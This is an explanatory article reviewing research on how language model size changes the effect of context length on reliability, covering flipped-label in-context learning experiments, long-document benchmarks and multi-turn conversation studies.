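# How Model Size Changes the Effect of Context Length on Language Model Reliability

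## Context length, model size and what counts as a reversal

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, appends it and repeats. Model size is the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Context length is the amount of text the program reads before it produces its next word. The two interact. Adding text to the context can make a large model more reliable and a small one less reliable, do the reverse, or affect both in the same direction by different amounts.

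### Terms

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long word such as "unforgettable" may take three tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. The instructions, any documents, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies all count towards it. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, distinct from the far larger body of text used in training. Windows have grown about five-hundredfold in six years. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens, while OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra*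 lists 1,050,000. Small models have long windows too. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for Haiku 5.5, one of the company's small models. It equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages.

Researchers often count context in units larger than tokens. A shot is one worked example placed in the context, such as "cheese → fromage" before a word to translate. A turn is one exchange between a user and a model. The context grows with each turn because the model processes the whole conversation again for every reply. If each exchange is 500 tokens long, the twenty-first reply comes after about 10,000 tokens of history.

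A model's name usually includes its parameter count, with "8B" meaning eight billion. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Companies often keep the number secret for commercial models, so outsiders have to infer from names and prices which of two models is larger.

In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the context, with no change to the model's parameters. A model shown ten English words with their French equivalents, then an eleventh English word alone, will probably supply the French. Brown and colleagues called the setting "few-shot" when the context contains several examples, "one-shot" when it contains one, and "zero-shot" when it contains only an instruction.

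A base model has learned only to predict text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to later training, gives the standard example: a base model asked for the capital of France may reply "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of quiz questions are a common kind of text. Post-training is further training that turns the predictor into an assistant, which answers "Paris". It typically starts with instructions paired with good answers, then rewards the answers that people or an automatic checker rate highly. Unlike in-context learning, it changes the model's parameters. A thinking model has been post-trained to write out reasoning before it answers, so it may work through a sum line by line before stating the total. That reasoning also takes up context, although Anthropic removes most of it before the next turn.

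Studies in this field often use negative log-likelihood (NLL), which measures how unlikely a model finds a given answer. If the model assigns the answer probability p, the NLL is −ln p, measured in nats. An answer with probability 0.5 scores 0.69 nats and one with probability 0.01 scores 4.61, so a lower score means the model finds the answer more likely. NLL can show changes that a count of right and wrong answers misses, such as when the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6 but the model still gives the same answer.

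The second is the power law, a relation of the form y = C × n^(−α). Suppose an NLL starts at C = 2 with one shot and α is 0.5. Then every fourfold increase in examples halves it, to 1 at four shots and 0.5 at sixteen. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, log y = log C − α log n, so papers describe the relation by its intercept, set by the starting level C, and its slope, set by the rate α. If one model has a lower intercept but a shallower slope than another, their lines cross. Kaplan and colleagues found that average NLL fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of about 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplied it by 0.95. They also found that, for a model of fixed size, NLL followed a power law in a token's position within the context, so the model predicted a token better when more text came before it.

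### Reliability as a function of two variables

Let R(N, L) be the reliability of a model with N parameters after it has read a context of L tokens. Depending on the task, R may be the share of questions the model answers correctly or the share of harmful requests it refuses, as long as a higher number means better behaviour. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, similarly write accuracy as a function of context length, with one curve for each model.

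An unstated assumption behind the notation is that N and L can change while everything else stays fixed. This is rarely quite true for N. The best comparisons use several sizes from one model family, where the developer kept the training recipe nearly the same, but even there the recipe tends to vary between sizes. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an unusually open family with a 7B and a 32B version, reports that the developers gave the smaller model 50 billion tokens of training to extend its context and the larger one 100 billion. If the 32B model then handles long documents better, the reason could be its size or the extra training.

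### Three patterns

With two models and two context lengths, R(N, L) is a table with four cells. People use the phrase "the effect of context depends on size" to describe three quite different patterns in such a table.

In pattern (a), more context raises R for one size and lowers it for another.

| Invented numbers | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 70% | 60% |
| Large model | 80% | 90% |

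The larger model leads in both columns here. What differs is the direction of travel.

In pattern (b), the curves of the two models cross, so their order changes with L.

| Invented numbers | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 70% | 65% |
| Large model | 85% | 50% |

Long context harms both models in this table, but the model that is better for short conversations is the worse of the two for long ones.

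In pattern (c), all the models move the same way by different amounts, and their order holds.

| Invented numbers | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 40% |
| Large model | 90% | 75% |

Only (a) and (b) count as reversals, because pattern (c) depends on the choice of measure. In the last table, the small model loses 20 percentage points of accuracy and the large one loses 15, which suggests that the small model is more fragile. But the small model's error rate grows by a factor of 1.5, from 40% to 60%, while the large model's grows by a factor of 2.5, from 10% to 25%, which suggests that the large model is more fragile.

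Statisticians worked this out long before language models. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, separate quantitative interactions, which a change of scale can remove, from qualitative ones, which no change of scale can remove. Their example of the second kind comes from a large British study of women's health. Among women of normal weight, those who had used a certain hormone therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had never used it; among obese women the figure was 0.67. However one stretches the risk scale, the therapy goes with more cancer in one group and less in the other. Patterns (a) and (b) are robust in the same way, since stretching a scale cannot turn a rise into a fall or put second place first. (Swapping accuracy for NLL is a bigger change than stretching a scale. The two measure different things, and a reversal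 in one need not appear in the other.)

Dhara and Sheth's results are a real example of pattern (c), and they show how hard it is to interpret. Dhara and Sheth tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on 200 questions that require combining facts from several passages, adding irrelevant passages to lengthen the context from 256 tokens to 2,048. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5% for the larger model and from 50.5% to 26.0% for the smaller. The larger model lost more in percentage points (27.0 against 24.5) but slightly less as a share of its starting accuracy (47% against 49%). With 200 questions, neither difference is likely to mean much, so the irrelevant text probably hurt both models about equally.

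Pattern (c) can also occur when added context improves scores. Brown and colleagues found that examples in the context helped GPT-3 models of every size on most tasks, and that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as the models grew. This shows that size changes how much context helps. People sometimes cite it as proof of the stronger claim that size changes the kind of effect context has.

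Crossing curves also appear in the early literature. Kaplan and colleagues compared models trained on contexts of only 8 tokens with models trained on 1,024. On the very first tokens of a passage, even modestly sized 8-token models beat the largest 1,024-token models, because they could devote all their capacity to short-range prediction. These 8-token models led at very short L but could not use longer contexts. Because the models differed in training length as well as size, the crossing is weak evidence about the effect of size.

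Context may harm one model and have no effect on another. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions* (2020) calls this an "absence/presence" interaction and classes it as qualitative, along with true changes of sign. For language models, it is safer to put this case under (c), provided the models stay in the same order, because "no effect" often means an effect too small for the test to detect. Accuracy can also fall and then rise as context grows. In the fact-checking experiments of *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), the accuracy of the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3, an open model, dipped at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. Someone who tested only 2,000 and 4,000 tokens would report that more context hurts these models, and someone who tested only 4,000 and 8,000 would report that it helps. Any claim of a reversal should therefore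 state the context lengths compared, and it is much more convincing if the reversal holds across several of them.

### Presence, amount and content

An experiment on context can vary whether any context is present (asking a question with and without a document attached), how much there is (attaching one document or fifty), or what it contains (attaching an accurate document or a false one of the same length).

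GPT-3's scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, illustrate the first two. The largest model got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as the experimenters could use. Going from no examples to one is a change in presence, and adding more is a change in amount. Only the change in amount is evidence about the slope of R along L. The two changes can have different effects, because a single example may help mainly by showing the expected format, and further examples may then add little.

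Several well-known results about model size and context vary only the content of the context. For example, the flipped-label experiment in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) replaces the correct labels on the examples with wrong ones but keeps the number of examples the same. Such results show how far a model follows what it reads when that conflicts with what it learned in training, which matters for safety. But because they hold context length fixed, they cannot show what happens to small and large models as the context grows.

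The amount of context is hard to separate from its content, because nobody can lengthen a context without adding something to it. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long context and asked for the code. Some contexts had neutral filler, and others had filler in the same format as the hidden sentence, with nouns drawn at random from a list of 51, so a filler sentence sometimes gave the river a different code. Contexts with this second kind of filler had an average of 0.8 such contradictions at 512 tokens and 50.5 at 32,768 tokens. A 1.5B model lost almost no accuracy with neutral text of the same length. Accuracy fell steeply as the same-format filler grew longer, and a researcher who tested only that filler could easily have blamed length.

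However, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, padded exam and arithmetic problems with blank space and still saw accuracy fall in most of their tests. Liu's task was looking up a fact, while theirs was mostly reasoning, which may explain much of the disagreement. Either way, R(N, L) is well defined only if the experimenter specifies what fills the L tokens.

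### Why this matters for safety testing

Much of what researchers know about the inner workings of language models comes from small ones, which are cheap to run. Anyone can download the open ones and examine their internals. Liu used a workstation and a laptop to run more than 126,000 trials on models of 0.5B to 3B parameters, and recorded in each trial how much attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier token) went to the hidden sentence. Outsiders cannot record attention in a leading commercial model, and training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. Researchers therefore often study a smaller model as a proxy for the large one.

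The models that people use are large and process long contexts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that works on a single problem for days. Current models accept about a million tokens, but Liu's longest contexts were about 32,000 tokens and Dhara and Sheth's were about 2,000. A typical experiment therefore fills in the four-cell table's cell for a small model with a short context, while the cell that matters for safety is the one for a large model with a long context.

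How bad that is depends on the pattern. Under (c), tests on small models at several lengths at least get the direction right. If long conversations weaken a small model's refusals, they weaken the large model's too, and only the amount is uncertain. Under (b), a developer who compares two models in short tests and releases the better one may be releasing the one that behaves worse after a few hundred turns. Under (a), tests on small models get the direction wrong. A tester could find that long contexts make a small model safer and approve a large model that long contexts make more dangerous. More experiments on small models can't rule this out because, as König and colleagues point out, researchers can check whether a result carries over to a larger scale only by testing at that scale.

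## The view that larger models follow their context more closely

Much of what makes a word predictable is in the text before it, such as a name from two pages back, a rhyme scheme, or a list in which every entry ends with a price. Larger models predict words better, so they are presumably also better at finding patterns in their context. If so, good examples in the context should help a larger model more, and bad ones should hurt it more, because a consistent run of wrong answers is also a pattern. A larger model could then be more accurate than a smaller one when the examples are correct but less accurate when they are wrong.

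### Flipped labels

The view goes back to *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, by Jerry Wei and colleagues. A model given labelled examples can recognise the task and answer from its prior, meaning the associations it learned in training, or it can work out from the examples which inputs go with which labels. Both methods give the same answer when the labels are correct, so Wei and colleagues flipped the labels to tell the two methods apart.

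| Invented review | Label in the context |
|---|---|
| "A warm and very funny film" | negative |
| "Two hours I will never get back" | positive |
| "The best performance of her career" | negative |
| "Dull from start to finish" | positive |
| "A script full of surprises" | ? |

A model that relies on what it learned in training will answer "positive" for the last review, while one that has picked up the pattern in the examples will answer "negative". Wei and colleagues marked answers against the true labels, so "negative" counts as wrong. Guessing would score 50%, so a score well below that shows that the model is following the flipped examples. A model that scores 80% with correct labels would score 20% if it flipped every answer.

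The real prompts had 16 examples per class, or 32 in total for a two-way choice like this one. The share of flipped labels ran from 0% to 100%, and at 50% the labels are random. The six two-way tasks included film reviews, hate speech and spotting duplicate questions, with 100 test items each. The models came from five families: GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters; InstructGPT and Codex, two later OpenAI families of unpublished size; and Google's PaLM at 8B, 62B and 540B, with and without instruction tuning. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison because its three versions differ only in size.

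With correct labels, the larger models did better. As the share of flipped labels rose, the small models' accuracy stayed almost flat, and often it did not drop below 50% even when every label was wrong. The large models' accuracy fell far below 50%. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, the most capable InstructGPT model in the test, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and the lowest PaLM score was 31%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior appears only in large models, which surprised them because larger models presumably have stronger priors to override.

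The largest GPT-3 model fits this view poorly. It has 175 billion parameters, yet flipping the labels in its prompt only lowered its accuracy to chance, rather than below it. Wei and colleagues therefore counted every GPT-3 model as "small", which makes the claim partly circular because it defines size by the result. Part of the explanation may be that this model was weak at the tasks to begin with. On two of them it was at chance even with correct labels, and a model that cannot tell duplicate questions from different ones cannot reverse its answers when the labels are flipped. Either way, something besides the number of parameters matters. Instruction tuning also matters, since the instruction-tuned PaLM models never fell below chance.

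### Unrelated labels

In a second test, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, labeling bad reviews "foo" and good ones "bar". What a model already knows about the word "positive" doesn't help here, so it can succeed only by learning from the examples which word goes with which kind of review.

Small models lost a lot of accuracy when the examples used arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" instead of meaningful ones, while large models lost little. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B stayed near chance with the arbitrary labels, but PaLM-540B did well. The largest Codex model scored above 80% on the same task, while the two smaller ones performed at about chance. Following the context closely helps here because the examples are accurate despite their odd labels, and larger models get more out of them.

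Comparing the two tests shows that learning a pattern and overriding a prior are different abilities. On film reviews, text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model, scored 74 percentage points higher with foo and bar as labels than with flipped labels. It could learn arbitrary labels from 32 examples but could not apply labels that contradicted the meaning of the words.

Larger models did not do better on every kind of pattern. Wei and colleagues also gave the models lists of numbers labeled according to a hidden linear rule. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model beat chance by 19 percentage points and the smaller ones by no more than 9. Among the PaLM models, however, size made little difference, and the 540B version did no better than the 8B one.

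### Small models that follow too

On one of the six flipped-label tasks, classifying sentences as subjective or objective, accuracy dropped in every model family at every size. Wei and colleagues could not explain the drop. Small models may have only a weak prior about those two words, so the flipped examples would have little to override.

Later work found more exceptions. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) included models of 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, some with a different architecture from the usual one. On tasks about understanding a given text, all the models learned flipped labels from examples, and the small ones improved with more examples.

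*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a case where all six models tested followed their context. The prompts had eight examples with the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The base models, which ranged from 0.8B to 8B, chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, and four never did. With a balanced mix of labels, they had scored between 51% and 86%. Liu reports a stronger effect in larger models because the 8B model's score fell the most, by 86 percentage points. But it fell further only because it started higher, and three other models also fell to zero. The 8B model was the only one of its size in the study.

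A model can repeat the only label it is shown without understanding the sentences, but to follow flipped labels it has to distinguish good reviews from bad ones and then swap the names. These exceptions suggest a narrower version of the view, in which larger models are better at following patterns that depend on meaning, while models of all sizes copy what appears in their context.

### The feature-coverage theory

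Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, repeated the flipped-label test on open Llama models from 3B to 70B and tried to explain the results. They used five tasks, with 16 examples per prompt and 1,000 test prompts per task, ten times as many test prompts as in the original study. As in that study, the small models' accuracy stayed roughly flat as more labels were flipped, while the large models' fell steeply, both with and without chat training.

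Their explanation is that small models rely on a few important features of the input, while larger models also cover unimportant ones and so pick up more noise. They proved this for a much simpler system than a language model. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn from a bell curve, and its label is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights change from task to task, so the model has to infer them from the examples in its context. The model is a single attention layer, simplified so that its output is a weighted sum of the example labels. Its size is the rank r of its attention matrix, the number of independent input directions it can use.

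Shi and colleagues showed that the best possible model of rank r keeps the r directions along which the inputs vary most and discards the rest. If each prompt in its training contained a large number of examples, its expected squared error on a new task is approximately

U + [(r + 1) × S + r × U + r × σ²] / M

where M is the number of examples in the context, S is the strength of the signal in the directions the model covers, U is the strength of the signal in the directions it misses, and σ² is the amount of random error in the labels. Raising r has two opposite effects. The model misses less, so U shrinks, but every extra direction also lets in noise, so the part in brackets grows.

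If four directions contain the whole signal, with S = 1 and U = 0, and the context has 16 examples with no label errors, a model of rank 4 has an error of 5/16, or 0.31, and a model of rank 12 has an error of 13/16, or 0.81. Label errors with σ² = 1 raise the smaller model's error to 0.56 and the larger model's to 1.56, so the gap doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. A second version of the theory measures size by the number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In that version, if two of eight features matter, the smaller model picks up half as much noise as the larger.

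Shi and colleagues say that the gap appears only if there is noise in both the training data and the prompt. In this theory, a longer context with the same rate of random errors reduces the larger model's disadvantage, because the errors average out. The bracket is divided by M, so with 64 examples instead of 16, the gap in the example above shrinks from 1.0 to 0.25.

This theory may not carry over fully to real models, because rank is only a loose stand-in for parameter count and a language model has dozens of layers. A more serious problem is that the theory treats flipped labels as random errors, whereas flipping every label is systematic. In the linear-regression version, the output is a weighted sum of the example labels, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the output exactly, whatever the rank. Small models in the theory would therefore follow fully flipped labels as closely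 as large ones, which is the opposite of what both teams observed. The theory also leaves out the prior, since its labels are numbers without meanings and its models have no existing association with "positive" for the flipped labels to contradict.

The evidence on how real models handle noise is also mixed. Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to each review and measured attention in the last layer of two Llama 2 models. The 13B model attended mostly to the review, while the 70B model attended to both the review and the added sentence, as the theory predicts. But when Wei and colleagues replaced words in their foo-and-bar prompts, small models did no better than guessing once 25–50% of the words were replaced, while large models usually reached that point only at 75–100%. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B with distracting material in the context.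 The larger models generally lost less accuracy, although 14B and 32B were nearly identical. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest models in two families were four times as resistant to false claims in the context as the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens. The copying fits the theory, but the resistance to false claims is hard to reconcile with the broad form of the view, in which any kind of bad context should harm larger models more.

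### Examples against word meaning

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, returned to tasks where the model has prior expectations about the labels. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 base model on easy distinctions, such as animals against food, with twelve examples per prompt. Each prompt came in two versions, one with natural labels and one with swapped labels. For each version they measured the margin, in nats, by which the model favours the label that fits the examples over the other label.

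The examples and the meaning of the words push the model toward the same answer when the labels are natural, and toward opposite answers when the labels are swapped. Half the sum of the two margins therefore measures the effect of the examples, and half the difference measures the effect of word meaning.

| Qwen3 base model | Pull of examples | Pull of word meaning | Margin with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
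| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Larger models have stronger priors, as Wei and colleagues presumed, but the influence of the examples grows faster with model size. In the smallest model the two cancel out, while the 8B model favours the swapped label by 1.05 nats, or odds of nearly three to one. The ability to follow swapped labels seems to develop gradually rather than appear suddenly, although four model sizes are not many to judge by.

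Gao and Gao then removed attention heads one at a time to measure their effects. Some heads, which they call readers, find the examples of the same class as the new item and copy their labels. Others, which they call brakes, suppress competing answers, including the label that would be correct under its usual meaning. The combined effect of the brakes on word meaning rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, and the readers' effect also grew. This explanation does not depend on noise: a larger model follows swapped labels because it is better at looking up relevant examples and suppressing the labels' usual meaning. It explains the fully flipped case better than the feature-coverage theory, though only for short labelling tasks and models up to 8B.

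### Obedience or unreliability

One can reasonably object that the flipped answer, treated so far as a mistake, is the right one. A person who saw 32 reviews with swapped labels would probably swap the next label too. Wei and colleagues used a bare "Input/Output" template by default, which gives a model little information about the task beyond the examples. A base model is trained only to continue text, and after 32 swapped labels the most likely next label is another swapped one. On this reading, the small models are the unreliable ones because they cannot follow the pattern in the examples.

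Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the user wants. A clinic that files bad news under "positive", as in a positive test, wants the model to adopt its convention, but a company whose contractor mixed up two spreadsheet columns doesn't want the model to copy the mistake. The same output raises R, the measure of reliability, in the first case and lowers it in the second. The change of order in Wei and colleagues' results therefore depends on the marking scheme. If they had marked answers against the flipped labels, text-davinci-002 would have scored about 77% instead of 22.5%, and the large models would have led at both ends of the range.

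One way to settle the matter is to state in the question what the user wants. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, built a test of 3,500 questions based on 700 false theories from physics, history and five other subjects. In one question, the user presents a made-up law of mechanics, in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, and gives three worked answers that fit it. The user then asks for the *actual* average net force on a real 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The correct answer is 8 newtons, but the false law gives 24. A model that answers 24 has found the pattern in the worked answers but applied it to a question about real physics.

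Li and colleagues reported the share of answers that matched reality, counting only answers that matched either reality or the false rule. Among Qwen3 base models, that share fell from 27.6% at 0.6B to 24.1% at 14B, while scores on an ordinary test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%. The fall is small, and almost all of it came between 8B, where the share was still 27.5%, and 14B. Some kinds of further training, such as symbol tuning, which trains models on arbitrary labels, produce larger changes. The results are therefore weak evidence that larger models are worse at recognising when a rule doesn't apply. They are better evidence that size alone doesn't improve this ability, even though the larger models were much better at learning rules.

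Among current commercial models given the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol matched reality 55.1% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.6%. Their developers do not publish the models' sizes, so the difference cannot be attributed to size. The results do show that current models still have the problem seen in 2023 models. Following the context is even harder to defend as obedience when the context contains a run of harmful answers or the model's own earlier mistakes, because few users or developers would want the model to continue those patterns.

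### The number of examples

Wei and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Gao and Gao all kept the number of examples fixed when they flipped labels, so their results show an effect of content, not length.

Wei and colleagues varied the number of examples in the foo-and-bar test. In the three model families they checked, larger models gained more from each increase. This is evidence about the amount of context, and it supports the favourable half of the view, that larger models make better use of helpful context.

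For harmful examples, Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, varied both model size and the number of flipped examples, from one to eight. The study's headline is that models of 1B to 12B cannot flip their labels at all, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. That figure is zero by definition. It counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can do both. The ordinary accuracy scores are more useful. These are for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, marked against the true labels:

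| Model | Film reviews, 1 flipped example | Film reviews, 8 | News topics, 1 | News topics, 8 | Sentence inference, 1 | Sentence inference, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 84.0% | 66.9% | 74.1% | 68.4% | 44.0% | 39.6% |
| 4B | 87.0% | 81.6% | 79.6% | 66.2% | 70.3% | 61.6% |
| 12B | 90.1% | 63.0% | 81.3% | 46.9% | 79.9% | 69.7% |

On film reviews and news topics, the 12B model goes from best to worst as the number of flipped examples increases. This is pattern (b), a real change in the models' ranking as the context grows. The obedience objection is weaker here because the prompts explicitly ask for the sentiment or the topic. The extra length doesn't explain the drop, since with eight *correct* examples the 12B model scored 93.1% on film reviews, slightly better than with one.

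The reversal does not occur on every task, though. On sentence inference, the 12B model scores highest throughout. On film reviews, the 4B model is the most robust of the three, so the harm does not rise steadily with size. On hate speech, Krishna Kumar found that the 1B model fell furthest, from 71.0% to 35.9%, which is the opposite of what the view predicts.

Eight examples are also a very short context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) provides limited evidence about longer ones. It compared three sizes of Gemma 3 over the same two conversations and found that the internal representations of the 12B and 27B models changed more than those of the 4B model. This could be because larger models follow their context more closely, but it could also be because the 4B model was worse at processing context in general, and the study could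 not separate the two explanations.

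## The view that larger models use long contexts more reliably

If larger models are better at finding patterns in their context, they should lose less accuracy on long documents. They should find the relevant clause in a contract more often, and the other hundred pages should affect their answers less. In its strongest form, the view is that a larger model gains more from each added token and stays accurate over longer inputs, so developers can fix long-context failures by building larger models.

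### Loss by position in the context

The view dates from 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues measured NLL at each position in 1,024-token passages, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models had lower NLL at every position except the first token, which has no earlier text to predict it from. Their NLL also fell faster over the early tokens, which Kaplan and colleagues suggested was because larger models need less text to detect a pattern. This only partly supports the view, since a model that learns a lot from the first hundred tokens may have less to gain from the next thousand.

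*Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) provides more direct support. It describes long-context versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in sizes from 7B to 70B. Their NLL followed a power law plus a constant:

NLL = A × c^(−β) + E

Here c is the number of context tokens, and E is the part of the NLL that no amount of context removes. The exponent β was higher for the larger models. As an example with invented numbers, if β is 0.1 for a small model and 0.2 for a large one, lengthening the context from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens removes 24% of the small model's reducible NLL and 43% of the large model's. Scores on four long-context benchmarks, with prompts of up to 16,384 tokens, also rose with every increase in model size.

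Many words are predictable from the sentence or two before them, so an average over all tokens is a poor measure of how well a model uses distant text. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, looked only at tokens that depend on distant text. They ran an 8B Llama model over 32,000-token texts and picked the tokens it predicted well from the whole text but much worse from a 4,000-token stretch. They trained models of five sizes, from 31 million to 821 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They modelled the negative log-likelihood on the chosen tokens as a constant plus three power laws, one each for model size, ordinary training and long-context training. A formula fitted to the four smaller sizes predicted the largest model's results with an average error below 2%.

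Long-range prediction therefore improves smoothly with size, at least among models this small. But Qiao and colleagues took every measurement on 32,000-token texts, so they showed that larger models do better at that length, but not whether their performance declines less as texts grow to it.

The benefit of added context also depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports the same falling curve for video, frame by frame, but not for images, where the first pixels and those near the centre were the hardest to predict. In text, the early chapters of a novel help to predict the later ones, but the first file in a folder of unrelated documents may not help to predict the last.

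More context can make predictions worse. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) splits a model's loss into the loss of an ideal predictor, which falls as the context grows, and the gap between the trained model's loss and that ideal, which rises. In its experiments on web text, the best context length increased with the amount of training data. Developers often train larger models on more data, so an effect of data could be mistaken for an effect of model size.

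### Long documents

Questions about documents test reliability more directly, because each answer is right or wrong. The best-controlled evidence for the view comes from *RULER* (2024), a set of artificial long-context tasks. *RULER* compared 6B, 9B and 34B versions of Yi, an open model, all trained on the same mix of data and up to the same context length. The 34B model beat the 6B model at 4,000 tokens and lost a smaller share of its accuracy as the input grew. In the fact-checking experiments of *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Qwen3-32B had the steadiest accuracy of any model between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens.

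However, a model can be relatively stable as the context grows and still fail most tasks. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from a context and apply it. Every model did worse with longer contexts. GPT-5.1 was the most stable, but it solved only 16.2% of the tasks with contexts above 32,000 tokens.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a much larger test, putting 172 billion tokens through 35 open models. Roig filled a database with invented facts, generated documents from it with templates, and asked about single documents, about several documents together, and about things the documents never mention. That last group are trick questions, which catch models that make up answers. Roig tested 26 of the models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and 25 of them lost accuracy. The median change was a loss of 10.4 percentage points.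 Two families show quite different effects of size:

| Model | Accuracy at 32K tokens | Accuracy at 128K tokens | Points lost | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 44.2% | 10.0 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.8% | 42.1% | 27.7 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.8% | 58.3% | 26.5 | 69% |
| Qwen3 4B | 79.4% | 59.6% | 19.8 | 75% |
| Qwen3 30B | 78.0% | 69.9% | 8.1 | 90% |
| Qwen3 235B | 90.2% | 79.9% | 10.3 | 89% |

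The two larger Llama 3.1 models lost far more than the 8B model, both in points and as a share of their scores. The 70B model fell two points behind the 8B model. The trick questions probably explain part of this. The 8B model made up answers to 40% of them at 32,000 tokens and 32% at 128,000, while the 70B model's rate rose from 53% to 57%. The 405B model stayed ahead of both but fell behind Qwen3 4B, which has about a hundredth of its parameters.

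Among the Qwen3 models tested, the smallest, 4B, lost the most points as the context grew. It led the 30B model by one point at 32,000 tokens, then trailed it by 10 points at 128,000 and by 14 at 200,000. The optimistic view predicts this kind of reversal, but model size is ambiguous here. Qwen3 30B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it has more parameters than the 4B model but uses fewer at a time.

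Only Llama 3.2 1B improved, from 24.8% to 28.6%. This nominally fits pattern (a), where longer context helps one size and harms another, but Roig attributes the gain to noise. The model answered only 15% of the single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. Its rate of made-up answers also fell, from 47% to 28%, so the higher score is poor evidence that it used the longer context better.

Some models lose little accuracy as the context grows, until a point where it drops sharply. GLM 4.6, a large Chinese model, scored 93% at 32,000 tokens, 86% at 128,000 and 38% at 200,000. That last score is lower than a 3B Llama model's at 32,000 tokens.

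In Roig's test, a longer context also contains more documents, so questions that require counting or adding across all of them become harder in themselves. Dhara and Sheth avoided this problem in their comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini by adding only irrelevant passages. On questions that combine several passages, their table shows a drop of 0.270 for GPT-4.1 and 0.245 for GPT-4.1 mini. They write that the smaller model had a slightly larger drop, which is true only of the drop as a share of the starting score.

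Dhara and Sheth also used a simpler set of questions, each answerable from a single passage. On these, the larger model lost 6.5 points and the smaller one lost 2.5, so the larger lost more by either measure. With 200 questions, those losses amount to 13 answers and 5 answers. GPT-4.1 stayed ahead at every length on both sets. The comparison does not support the idea that scale solves the problem, because the larger model was no more robust than the smaller one.

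### Tasks revealed over several turns

In conversation, users often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One arithmetic problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later turns.

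The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks, which were writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, describing tables and summarising documents. They simulated more than 200,000 conversations, running each of 600 instructions ten times in every setting. When the models received all the pieces of an instruction at once as a bulleted list, they kept 95% of their original scores on average, so the rewording did little harm. When they received the pieces one turn at a time, their scores fell by an average of 39%.

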